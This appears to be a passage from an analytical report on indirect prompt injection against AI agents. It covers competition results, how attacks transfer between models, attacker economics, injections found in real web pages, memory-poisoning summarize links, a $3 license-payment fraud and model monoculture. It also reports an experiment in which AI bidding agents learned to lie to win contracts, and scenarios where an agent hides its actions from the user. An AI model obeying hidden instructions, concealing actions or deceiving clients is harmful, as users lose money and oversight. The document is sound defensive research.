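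A later competition covered only indirect prompt injection and also required that the agent hide what it had done. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe its 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools such as email and shopping sites, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a fake marketing email is meant to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

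A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. In most scenarios, an AI judge also scored the agent's reply to the user, and the attack counted as a failure if the reply revealed it. This requirement makes the results more relevant to the number of victims, because an unnoticed attack can keep running.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 AI models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time. The most resistant model was Claude Opus 4.5, with a success rate of 0.5%, and the least resistant was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 8.5%. Developers have since replaced both. Participants succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, and against Gemini in all 37.

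The concealment requirement ruled out many attacks that would otherwise have counted as successes. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in about half of those. Opus carried out the action in about 2% of attempts, and its reply passed in about a quarter of those. More capable AI models were not reliably harder to fool. Across all 13 models, higher scores on a science test were only weakly correlated with lower attack success, and the correlation could easily be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3).

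The 3.2% is not comparable with the 27.1% from 2025, because the later competition used newer AI models, a stricter definition of success and a different way of counting attempts. The competition's rates mainly show how hard it is to find a working attack, which affects the development cost C. They are not estimates of how often a hidden instruction works on the web, because an attempt in the competition was usually a new text that might never work on any agent, whereas someone who hides an instruction in a web page may have tested it first.

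How often a successful attack works again is more useful for estimating the acceptance rate a. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same AI models, many failed, but those on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Attacks on Opus had a success rate of 0.5%, so an attacker needs about 200 attempts to find one that works. If that attack then works half the time, it would succeed on about 500,000 of a million copies in the same situation.

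Successful attacks also rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition. Participants didn't run out of working attacks or learn to find them much faster.

### Which attacks carry over

To measure how well attacks transfer between AI models, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of AI model and scenario. They ran each attack once on all 13 AI models and two others, leaving out the computer-screen scenarios for AI models that couldn't read images. How often an attack transferred depended heavily on which AI model it had originally succeeded against.

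| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker AI models |

Attacks developed on the strongest AI model worked about as well on the others. For these attacks, the transfer rate t in the economic formula may be close to 1, far above the level at which splitting a population across different models deters an attacker. For attacks developed on Qwen and used against Opus, t is zero.

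Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting a basic weakness in how AI models follow instructions, and that most models share this weakness. A simpler explanation accounts for much of the pattern. Suppose attacks vary in strength, models vary in resistance, and an attack works when its strength exceeds the model's resistance. Any attack that beats the most resistant model then beats all the others, while one that beats a weak model may not be strong enough for the rest. Since 44% is well short of 100%, luck or weaknesses specific to each model must also play a part.

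Only 44 attacks in the test had beaten Opus, so the figures in the first row are rough. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one AI model for use on another, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. Some participants reused their work extensively, including one who contributed 63 almost identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine AI models.

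More recent AI models also share weaknesses. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes attacks on seven web-browsing agents in 1,024 tasks. The original attacks worked in at most 4% of tasks, but a search that revised each attack up to 64 times raised the success rate to 31% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the other five. Attacks succeeded against all seven agents in 284 tasks (28%). If the agents' weaknesses had been unrelated, this would have happened in only 7% to 13% of tasks.

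An attacker could beat Sonnet 5, the strongest agent, in about 314 tasks, and in nine out of ten of those, an attacker could beat all the other agents too. But the search revised the text separately for each agent, so the agents were vulnerable in the same situations, but not necessarily to the same text.

### Where an attacker should invest

O'Donnell's malware writers had to pick one kind of computer to attack, but because of this asymmetry, an attack that works on the most resistant AI model also works on many of the weaker ones.

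Suppose half of all agents run on a strong AI model and half on a weak one, and each success earns the attacker $5. The rates for Opus and Gemini imply that finding an attack takes 200 attempts on the strong model and 12 on the weak one. If each attempt takes $5 worth of the attacker's time, the two attacks cost $1,000 and $60 to find. The attack found on the strong model works on 50% of the strong copies and 60% of the weak ones, while the attack found on the weak model works on 50% of the weak copies and none of the strong ones.

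| Agents in use | Profit from attacking the strong AI model | Profit from attacking the weak AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −$725 | $65 |
| 1,000 | $1,750 | $1,190 |
| 100,000 | $274,000 | $124,940 |

When few agents are in use, an attacker does best to target the weak AI model. Beyond about 630 agents, targeting the strong model pays better, because the extra cost of attacking it is fixed while the number of extra victims grows with the number of agents. More deployment should therefore shift skilled attackers toward the most resistant AI models. People who use weaker models are exposed both to cheap attacks designed for those models and to expensive ones designed for stronger models.

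The asymmetry also gives users of strong AI models some protection. The competition's open-weight models, which anyone can download and attack in private, were generally among the weaker ones. Attacks developed on them rarely work on the strongest models, so an attacker who wants to beat those has to practice through accounts that the models' developers can monitor. Gray Swan relied on the same asymmetry when it published 95 attacks on Qwen, since none of them had worked on any model with private weights.

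### Does competition favor deceptive agents?

People wrote the attacks in both competitions to win prizes. Sellers can also have AI agents sell for them, and those agents may discover on their own that lying helps them sell. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evolving Deception* with 50 simulated contracts. In each, two AI agents bid for a job, and a client agent chose between them using only what they said. An auditor agent, which could see each bidder's true abilities and costs, counted the false claims. The client and auditor both ran on GPT-4o.

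The jobs gave bidders a reason to lie. In one example, a clothing company wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so an honest description would disqualify either bidder.

After a five-round session, a bidding agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. In the neutral condition, it received no guidance on honesty. It received advice to win without lying in a second condition, and to win by any means in a third. The table shows results before and after the rewrite for agents without explicit permission to deceive.

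| AI model | Win rate | Share of turns containing a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |

All six models lied more and won more. The lying was often deliberate: in the neutral condition, Gemini's notes recorded an explicit decision to deceive in 80% of turns. Deceptive strategies also worked better on new contracts. When Ying and colleagues tested strategies from one contract on nine others, Qwen won every time with the strategy it had developed under advice to deceive, but 67% of the time with the one developed under advice to be honest.

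The rise in lying is better evidence than the rise in wins. The win rates from before the rewrite are identical to those from a simpler test in which each bidder made a single proposal. The two bidders' win rates in that test add up to less than 20%, so the client apparently rejected both most of the time. In the longer debates, one bidder always won. If the win rates from after the rewrite come from debates, the change of format could explain part of the rise in wins.

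The experiment also doesn't show how a truthful bidder would do, because the bidders advised to be honest still made false claims. The advice reduced the share of turns with false claims to about 40%, but Gemini and Kimi still averaged more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 in the neutral condition. They seem to have made more false claims in fewer turns. Gemini won every contract this way.

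Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rivals cannot displace once it is common. A single rewrite can't establish that. They would need to let strategies compete over many generations and check whether honest bidders could become common again. The client also never learned who had delivered on their promises, and the bidders had no reputation to lose. The client was therefore like the frozen receiver in the signalling model, which predicts that deception will spread. Human experts agreed with the client's choice in 96% of sampled sessions, so people who saw only the bids would probably have made the same mistakes.

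### An experiment that varies the number of copies

Real attackers face harder conditions than the entrants in the later competition. Entrants could read the agent's whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organizers also asked developers to turn off the filters that normally screen what an AI model reads. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks rather than an estimate of how often attacks succeed in daily use.

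Attacks may succeed much less often under conditions less generous to the attacker. In a public challenge described by Willison (2026), all 6,000 attempts to attack an AI assistant failed. At the competition's lowest success rate, about 30 would have succeeded. Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, then moved closer to real conditions by starting to offer rewards for attacks on finished agent products (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

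None of these experiments tested whether attackers work harder when more copies are deployed. The organizers set the prizes, so an attack earned the same amount no matter how many agents ran on the AI model.

An experiment could test whether manipulation grows with the number of identical agents by randomly assigning participants to simulated markets with 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 shopping agents. Participants would earn money either by selling honestly or by deceiving agents, and would pay for each private test of a text. If each deception earned one cent, one text could earn at most $1 in the smallest market and $1,000 in the largest. The researchers could test each text on a few hundred copies and scale up the payment instead of running every copy.

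Another set of markets would have only 100 agents but pay $10 per deception, so the top prize would again be $1,000. If participants worked as hard in these markets as in the largest one, the number of copies would matter only because it raises the prize. In half of the markets of each size, a developer would see customers' complaints and could update every copy, while in the rest the copies would never change. For a further comparison, the agents in some markets would be divided among several AI models.

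The researchers would record how many participants chose to deceive, how much time and money they spent, the number of attempts, the success rate, total deceptions and profits. Participants in the same market affect one another, so each market would count as one observation, and the experiment would need dozens of markets. The signalling model predicts that total deceptions will keep rising with the number of copies if the copies never change, and will level off if the developer responds well. The economic model predicts that few people will attack the smallest markets.

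## What has been observed in attacks on deployed AI agents

Contest entrants attack AI agents to win a prize. Attackers outside contests must expect to benefit in some other way, and researchers can look for the text these attackers leave on web pages and in emails to deceive agents.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. A program first picked out pages with phrases typical of indirect prompt injection. The AI model Gemini then classified each suspicious text by its purpose and whether it fit the rest of the page, and people checked the results. The archive skips sites that require a login, so the search missed most social media.

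Most of the first matches were false alarms, such as research papers and security articles about prompt injection. Among the real cases, Google found pranks, such as an instruction to adopt a different tone, and helpful notes on how to summarize a page. Some site owners wanted AI assistants to promote their business. Others wanted to keep AI agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. A smaller number of cases were malicious attempts to steal data or delete the user's files.

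The malicious texts were unsophisticated. Most seemed to come from individual site owners experimenting, and few used the stronger methods that researchers had published in 2025. But Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google doesn't say how many malicious pages it found, which makes the 32% hard to interpret. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives counts from a search of 1.2 billion pages, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. The researchers rejected 57% of their 27,860 matches as false alarms and found 9,676 pages with real injections, about eight in every million pages searched. Two services that scan internet-connected machines supplied further cases, bringing the total to 15,387.

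| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by demanding useless output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Some instances have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Many of these people are not deceivers in the sense used here. Someone who asks AI models not to reuse a biography, for example, gains nothing from a false signal. Among those who seek a gain, promoters outnumber data thieves by more than 100 to one.

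The 32% rise Google reported may be based on few cases. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, the closest match to Google's malicious category is data theft plus injected commands, such as orders to delete a database, which total at most 170 instances. If Google's category is about that size, the rise is about 50 instances, and a single website could produce that many by repeating one text across its pages. One common text in the same data appeared on 1,463 pages at two hosts. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this.

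Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older versions of their pages in the Internet Archive. At least 5,672 of the roughly 9,700 pages already had an injection a year earlier, and at least 8,600 had one three months earlier. The number of such pages therefore grew by at most about 70% in the year to October 2025, and by at most 13% in the last three months. Growth was slower if other pages removed their injections during that time. The 13% is well below Google's 32% in three months, but it covers every kind of injection and a period that ends just before Google's begins.

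Few of these texts work. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 AI models to summarize the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for those with private weights. For small models, it was highest (8%) when they received only the plain text of the page, which removes the clues that someone had hidden the instruction.

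These rates are far below those for attacks that had already succeeded in Gray Swan's contest, probably because most people who hide instructions in web pages never test them. They are also averages over 100 texts, and the earlier experiments on repeated attacks suggest that a given text may work on most copies of an AI model or on almost none. A deceiver who tests texts first could therefore do much better than 0.6%. The trials covered only summaries, so they don't show whether an agent with tools would have gone on to do harm.

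### Companies that promote themselves

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported a more organized kind of manipulation. Many websites now have a button for summarizing the page with AI. Clicking it opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. On some sites, the request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that stored this might favor the company weeks later, when the user had forgotten the click.

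Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found at least 50 different texts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to a website. These tools let a business try to manipulate AI assistants with about as much effort as installing a plugin. Their makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO, or search engine optimization, means getting a site to rank higher in search results).

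Like other hidden orders, these imitate a genuine instruction from the user, and they also arrive through the user's own channel. Each success may gain the company more than a misleading product page would, because one click can influence many later recommendations. But each instruction is stored in one user's saved memory and doesn't affect anyone else's copy, so the company has to get each user to click.

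Microsoft counted distinct texts rather than attempts, and it isn't known how many people each text reached or how many of them clicked. Microsoft also didn't measure the success rate. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. It calls the practice a growing trend, but its count covers only one 60-day period, so it can't show growth.

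### Payment fraud and criminal tools

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two websites that look like the work of criminals. One posed as documentation for a software library and used hidden text to tell visiting agents that they had to buy a $3 license to fix an error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay with no spending limit, then ran it on 26 AI models with no real money at risk. The agent paid when running on four of them: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

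The other website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. When the agent also saw the official site, none of the 26 AI models accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the agent had other sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the agent saw nothing else. An agent that can find the original seems well defended against this kind of imitation, at least when the original is a single well-known website, but a claim like "best-selling headphones" has no official page to check it against.

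There is no evidence that any agent in real use paid the $3. The site's cryptocurrency wallet had received only larger payments, which Zscaler thinks may have come from earlier frauds. The page offered human visitors the same payment options, so even a $3 payment wouldn't have proved that an agent was the victim.

OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents. Its AI-generated summary says the two campaigns resulted in financial losses, but Zscaler reports no losses. Incident counts from such a database may therefore include attacks that were discovered but not shown to have caused losses.

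A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the small sum may be deliberate, since it avoids fraud alerts and stays within typical agents' spending limits. A fraudster who earns so little from each victim needs many of them, so this type of fraud should depend heavily on the number of agents in use.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that criminals sell tools for indirect prompt injection on closed forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Fifty payments of $3 would cover a month of the cheapest subscription. Getting them would take about 325 visits if the visiting agents were spread evenly across the 26 AI models Zscaler tested and behaved as they did in its test. In practice it would take more, because presumably few agents can spend money without a limit or a human's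 approval.

Proofpoint, another security company, calls the tools experimental and doubts that some of their output would work. It speculates that criminals haven't moved to AI agents on a large scale because deceiving people still pays so well, and expects this to change as companies deploy more AI applications.

The signalling model assumed that deceivers enter as soon as a page covers its costs. Proofpoint's explanation implies a higher threshold, because a criminal who already makes $500 a day from people would switch to agents only if they paid more. Attacks on agents could therefore stay rare for some time after they become profitable, then increase quickly once they pay better than attacks on people. A legitimate company that wants recommendations wouldn't have the same reason to wait, since it can promote itself to people and AI agents at once.

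Some criminals already attack AI systems that screen what reaches people. Proofpoint reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page with hidden text meant to get it past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Check Point Research noted in May 2026 that phishing emails had used invisible text to evade AI-powered filters. In these cases, the money still comes from people. A deceiver who gets past one widely used filter can reach everyone it protects, so uniform filters are attractive targets even if they hold nothing of value themselves.

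### A reported fivefold rise

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports the steepest increase. Detections of "longer malicious payloads" rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all prompts the company observed. Check Point takes this as a sign that indirect prompt injections, which it didn't count directly, also increased. It reasons that long malicious texts more often come from web pages, documents and agents than from a person typing.

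That reasoning is plausible, but a text's length is weak evidence of where it came from. Some of Check Point's other material also drops the qualification. In a press release, the company says that the increase is "consistent with" indirect prompt injection becoming routine, but a heading in its *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* states that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold.

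Two months is also too short a period to establish a trend. The share of malicious prompts could not have kept growing fivefold every two months, because it would have passed 100% by November 2026. The fivefold increase might reflect one large campaign, a new customer whose agents handle long documents, or an improved detector.

Google, Microsoft, Zscaler, Proofpoint and Check Point all sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about attacks. This doesn't make their findings wrong, though the headlines deserve more suspicion than the data. Google and Proofpoint both stress how immature the attacks are, even though this is a poor way to sell protection. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

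Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that security practitioners put prompt injection first among the risks of AI models for the third year running in a ranking by the nonprofit OWASP. By recorded incidents alone, it wouldn't have made the top ten. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to stop these attacks, so that few successful ones reach a public database. The low count could equally result from few serious attempts, or from many successes that nobody noticed.

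The research group Epoch AI polled US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident (*Data Insights*). These polls don't settle whether manipulation of agents is growing, because they asked about incidents of all kinds, and someone whose shopping agent was manipulated into choosing the wrong headphones would have nothing to report.

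### Attacks compared with agent use

A 32% rise every three months would come to about threefold growth in a year, but the capacity to run AI agents may have grown faster. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates for Epoch AI that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The table shows how the number of malicious pages per unit of each would change if Google's rate continued. The last row is a hypothetical doubling.

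| Compared with | Growth in a year | Malicious pages per unit after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 34% lower |
| Computing capacity | 2.6-fold | 17% higher |
| Number of regular AI users, if it doubles | 2-fold | 52% higher |

Whether the rate of attacks fell or rose depends on the denominator, and none of the denominators is a count of deployed agents. Capacity is the amount of work the world's chips could do, and actual use may have grown faster. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply, so chips may be busier than before. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled, but this doesn't show how many agents are deployed, because one person may run a single agent or fifty.

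Computing capacity is also a poor guide to the number of agents, because some AI models need far more of it than others. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable AI models, or billions on models that need less computing power.

The periods don't match well either. Google's figure covers three months and compares two snapshots, and the rate may have changed afterward.

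Even with a better denominator, malicious pages per agent would be a poor measure of danger, because one page can attack every agent that visits it. The danger to an agent depends on what share of the pages it visits are malicious. If that share triples, each visit is three times as likely to expose the agent to an attack, even if the number of agents grows 4.6-fold.

If the malicious share of pages triples and agents make 4.6 times as many visits, total attempts to deceive them increase about 14-fold. Successful deceptions would also increase 14-fold if the success rate stayed the same, but wouldn't increase at all if it fell to a fourteenth of its old level. Counts of malicious pages don't measure the success rate, and nobody has published a measurement of how it changed among deployed agents over the same period.

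This also means that the observations don't test the signalling model. If copies never adapt, the model predicts that the number of deceptive pages eventually grows in proportion to agents' visits. Threefold and 4.6-fold growth are close enough to fit this prediction, but the figures are so rough that they also fit many other explanations.

### Why attacks may be rising

Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because it thinks attackers weigh the effort an attack takes against what they could gain. In the past, indirect prompt injection was difficult, and an AI system that tried to follow a hidden instruction often failed. More capable AI systems are more valuable targets, and attackers can now use AI agents to automate their own work, so attacks take less effort.

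Both of Google's reasons could hold even if the number of copies stayed the same. Three quantities from the earlier calculations have been changing at once, because better agents raise the gain from each success (g), automation lowers the cost of an attack (c or C), and deployment raises the number of copies (N).

There is a fairly strong case that more capable agents will lead to more manipulation. A Forcepoint researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* says that an AI browser that can only summarize pages is low-risk, and that the impact of an attack grows with the agent's privileges. The $3 license fraud only works on agents that can make payments, so it might earn more from a thousand of those than from a million that can't. Practitioners seem to have noticed this. Coker reports that OWASP moved "excessive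 agency", which covers AI systems with more permissions or tools than they need, from sixth to third in its ranking.

The evidence that attacks have become cheaper comes mainly from the tools that businesses and criminals can now get. Reuse of the same texts also suggests this. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases, and Forcepoint's researchers told Help Net Security that shared templates on several websites suggest organized tools. But some of this reuse is probably innocent, since site owners also pass around jokes and snippets of code.

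Closer monitoring could make attacks appear to rise even if they didn't. This probably explains little of Google's 32% increase, because Google searched archived snapshots and so gave the November pages the same scrutiny as the February ones. The search could still overstate the increase if its list of phrases came mostly from recent attacks and missed older wording. Changes in monitoring could distort Check Point's figure more, because it depends on which customers the company had each month and what its detectors could recognize.

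Even a perfect count of attacks wouldn't show how much each cause contributed. Suppose that in one year agents make 4.6 times as many visits, attackers gain twice as much from each success, and the cost of an attack halves. A deceptive page's income then rises 18-fold relative to its cost. If the number of malicious pages triples that year, any of the three changes, or a combination, could be the cause.

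Researchers could learn more from events that change only one of these factors. When a company lets an existing agent make payments, the gain from each successful attack jumps, but the number of users stays about the same. Making the same agent free sharply increases the number of users without changing what the agent can do. Comparing attacks on the agent before and after each event would help to separate the effects. Researchers could also send one unchanged agent through the same sample of websites every month to measure attempted attacks per visit without any change in monitoring.

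### Do attackers favor popular AI models?

The little evidence available suggests that people who hide instructions in web pages mostly don't target a particular AI system, whereas the malware models predicted that attackers would concentrate on the most widely used one. Many put the instruction in a header, a part of the page's data that browsers don't display. Of the 7,887 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in headers, 96% used a general label for AI systems, and only 38 (0.5%) used one that named ChatGPT or OpenAI.

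This makes sense because any AI model can read an English sentence, whereas Windows malware doesn't run on a Mac. An author who addresses all AI models also reaches the users of the popular ones. But a general label doesn't prove that the attack works equally well on every model. The author may have tested it on only one, probably a popular one, and the label wouldn't show this. Many of the header texts are also defensive, so they are weak evidence about deceivers in particular.

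The companies in Microsoft's study had to choose which assistants to target, because each link opens one particular assistant. They created links for several, and Microsoft says that together they targeted every major AI platform. A company can reuse almost the same text for each, so covering the smaller assistants takes little extra work. Microsoft doesn't say how often each assistant was targeted, which would be the most direct test of whether popularity attracts deceivers.

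Check Point's finding that attackers "prefer commercial models" concerns the AI models that attackers use as tools, not the ones they attack, so it doesn't test whether manipulation grows as more identical copies are deployed.

Attacks aimed at a single AI model may also be the hardest to find. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that if a website shows its hidden instructions to only one kind of agent, Common Crawl records a harmless page. Public archives therefore overrepresent crude instructions addressed to every AI system and could miss most of the carefully targeted ones.

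## Tests of diversity as a protection for AI agents

Running agents on several AI models protects them only if the models have different weaknesses. A transfer rate measures how often an attack that works on one model also works on another, but a deceiver can use several attacks. For people who rely on a mixture of models, the number of different attacks needed to deceive most of the agents matters more than the transfer rate.

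### Counting the attacks

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a way to count them. For a pool of M AI models, they define

systemic adversarial robustness = k/M

where k is the smallest number of different attacks that together break a chosen share of the pool.

For a pool of four AI models, the measure is 1/4 if one attack breaks all four, and 1 if each model needs its own attack. The usual attack success rate is the same in both cases, because an attacker can break every model in either pool.

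The result can depend heavily on the share of the pool chosen as the target. Suppose one attack breaks three of the four AI models and a second attack breaks the last. Breaking the whole pool then takes two attacks for four models, a ratio of 1/2. A deceiver who needs to break only three-quarters of the pool needs one attack, which lowers the ratio to 1/4.

By definition, a pool also scores 1 if no set of attacks can break the chosen share. A high score can therefore mean that the AI models have different weaknesses, or that the attacker could find no weakness in some of them.

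Finding the smallest number of attacks that would break every model in a large pool is impractical, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a shortcut. They searched for one attack that broke as many AI models as possible, set those models aside, and repeated the search on the rest. This can overestimate how many attacks an ideal attacker would need. For example, two attacks that break three models each might cover a pool of six, but the search could start with one that breaks four and then need two more for the others.

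### The effect of a shared teacher

The study first tested small programs that recognize handwritten digits, in three pools of 20. Programs in the first pool differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the second also differed in their training data and settings, and those in the third differed in all these ways and in network design. The attacker needed substantially more attacks against the third pool than against the other two, even when allowed to alter the images more. But the third pool was also the most accurate, so its programs may have been harder to break individually.

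The next experiment used distillation, in which developers train one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Distillation is an inexpensive way to pass on abilities, and developers routinely train open AI models on the outputs of a few leading ones. A single teacher labeled 240,000 images of digits, and the 20 programs from the most varied pool trained on those labels. Afterward, far fewer attacks were enough to break 85% of the programs because they had more weaknesses in common, although attacks on individual programs succeeded about as often as before.

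Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then tried this with language models. They gave each model 100 harmful requests, with added text meant to make it comply. The table shows the average number of attacks that succeeded against every model in a pool.

| Pool | Before distillation | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude Opus outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight AI models from five developers | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
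| Six AI models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |

Breaking half of a pool was much easier than breaking all of it. It took about 2.0 attacks before distillation and 1.4 at the end in the pool of eight, and about 1.2 and 1.0 in the pool of six. Variety protected the last few AI models in each pool far more than the first few, so it would have done little to stop a deceiver who wanted many victims but didn't need all of them.

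These averages can fall because the AI models' weaknesses overlap more or because individual models become easier to break. The second is possible because the study counted a request as needing eight attacks (or six) if the search never broke the whole pool for it. The six models also started without any safety training, and some may at first have failed to give a harmful answer just because they were poor at following requests.

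A pool of ten small AI models helps separate these explanations. Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lowered systemic adversarial robustness at 85% coverage by 15.0%, but individual robustness by only 5.3%. Systemic robustness also dropped earlier, after about 5% of one pass through the training data, while individual robustness dropped after 15%.

But the two percentages aren't directly comparable. To break 85% of ten AI models, an attack must break nine, so it fails if at least two resist. If resistance were rare and independent, a 5.3% fall in each model's resistance would cut the chance of that by about 10%. Part of the 15.0% could therefore arise without any new overlap.

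The study also has no control group in which each AI model learned from a different teacher, so it can't show how much of the decline comes from sharing a teacher and how much from the extra training. Sharing a teacher is a plausible cause, since individual weakness hardly changed in the digit experiment.

This is indirect evidence about deceptive web pages. The main attacks used access to the AI models' internals to try to get harmful answers from a chatbot. Nobody tried to mislead an agent that was shopping or reading email for a user. But if distillation has a similar effect on agents' weaknesses to deceptive web pages, the earlier revenue calculation should count fewer distinct types than there are AI models on the market.

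### Optimal agents that all fail together

Agents can also become alike because each has learned to choose well. *The Clone Game* (2026) proves that a population of agents can earn the highest possible total payoff, with no agent able to gain by changing its behavior, while a single probe exploits them all.

Suppose a million agents can pay through either of two equally good services. If they all use the first, none of them would do better by switching, but a fraud that works on that service can reach them all. If half used each service, the fraud would reach only half of them. Tests of individual agents would not detect this difference, because every agent would do just as well in either case.

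The paper measures this risk with a quantity called collision, which here is the chance that two agents picked at random make the same choice. Collision is 1 if every agent uses the same service and 0.5 if they split evenly between two. A 70/30 split gives 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If an attack works only on agents that make a particular choice, collision is also its expected transfer rate, because an attack made for one random agent works on another exactly when both made the same choice.

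The proposed remedy modifies Hedge, a standard learning rule in which an agent gives each option a weight and raises the weights of options that earn high rewards. The new rule adds a bonus for options that few other agents are using, and gives each agent a private niche. Without something private, identical agents would probably all see the same rarely used option and move to it together. If the bonus fades over time, agents learn almost as well as they would without it.

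In six simple games with fixed payoffs, the new rule cut average attack success from .613 under Hedge to .472, and collision from .569 to .430. It kept 94% of the total payoff.

These games differ greatly from real deployments. The agents are short formulas that pick from a list of options and require information about how common each option is. The attacks exploit the agents' choices, whereas a hidden instruction exploits a weakness in how an AI model reads text, so two shopping agents that prefer different headphones may still obey the same hidden instruction.

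AI models may also be poor at staying different on purpose. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues had people and AI models play games that rewarded them for matching or differing. The AI models were very similar to begin with. They adjusted to the rewards, as people did, but were worse than people at staying different when the games rewarded it.

### Different names, similar weaknesses

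A company that wants variety will probably start by using AI models from different developers. This works well against some attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested text strings that a program had optimized to attack a small Qwen model. The strings still worked 25% to 36% of the time on a larger Qwen model, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

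Attacks in ordinary English seem to transfer between models much better. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built web pages with pop-ups that look like routine notices but lead to an attacker's site. A program revised each pop-up for up to ten rounds to get it past one defense. The researchers then tested pages that had worked against one agent on agents from two other families of AI models. The pages worked more than 80% of the time in all 42 set-ups.

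If each of the other two agents resists fewer than 20% of the same pages, at least 60% of the pages succeed against all three. For those pages, systemic adversarial robustness is 1/3, the lowest possible value for a pool of three. The distillation study relied mainly on optimized strings, but most instructions found on real websites are in ordinary language, so the study's counts may make mixed pools look safer than they are.

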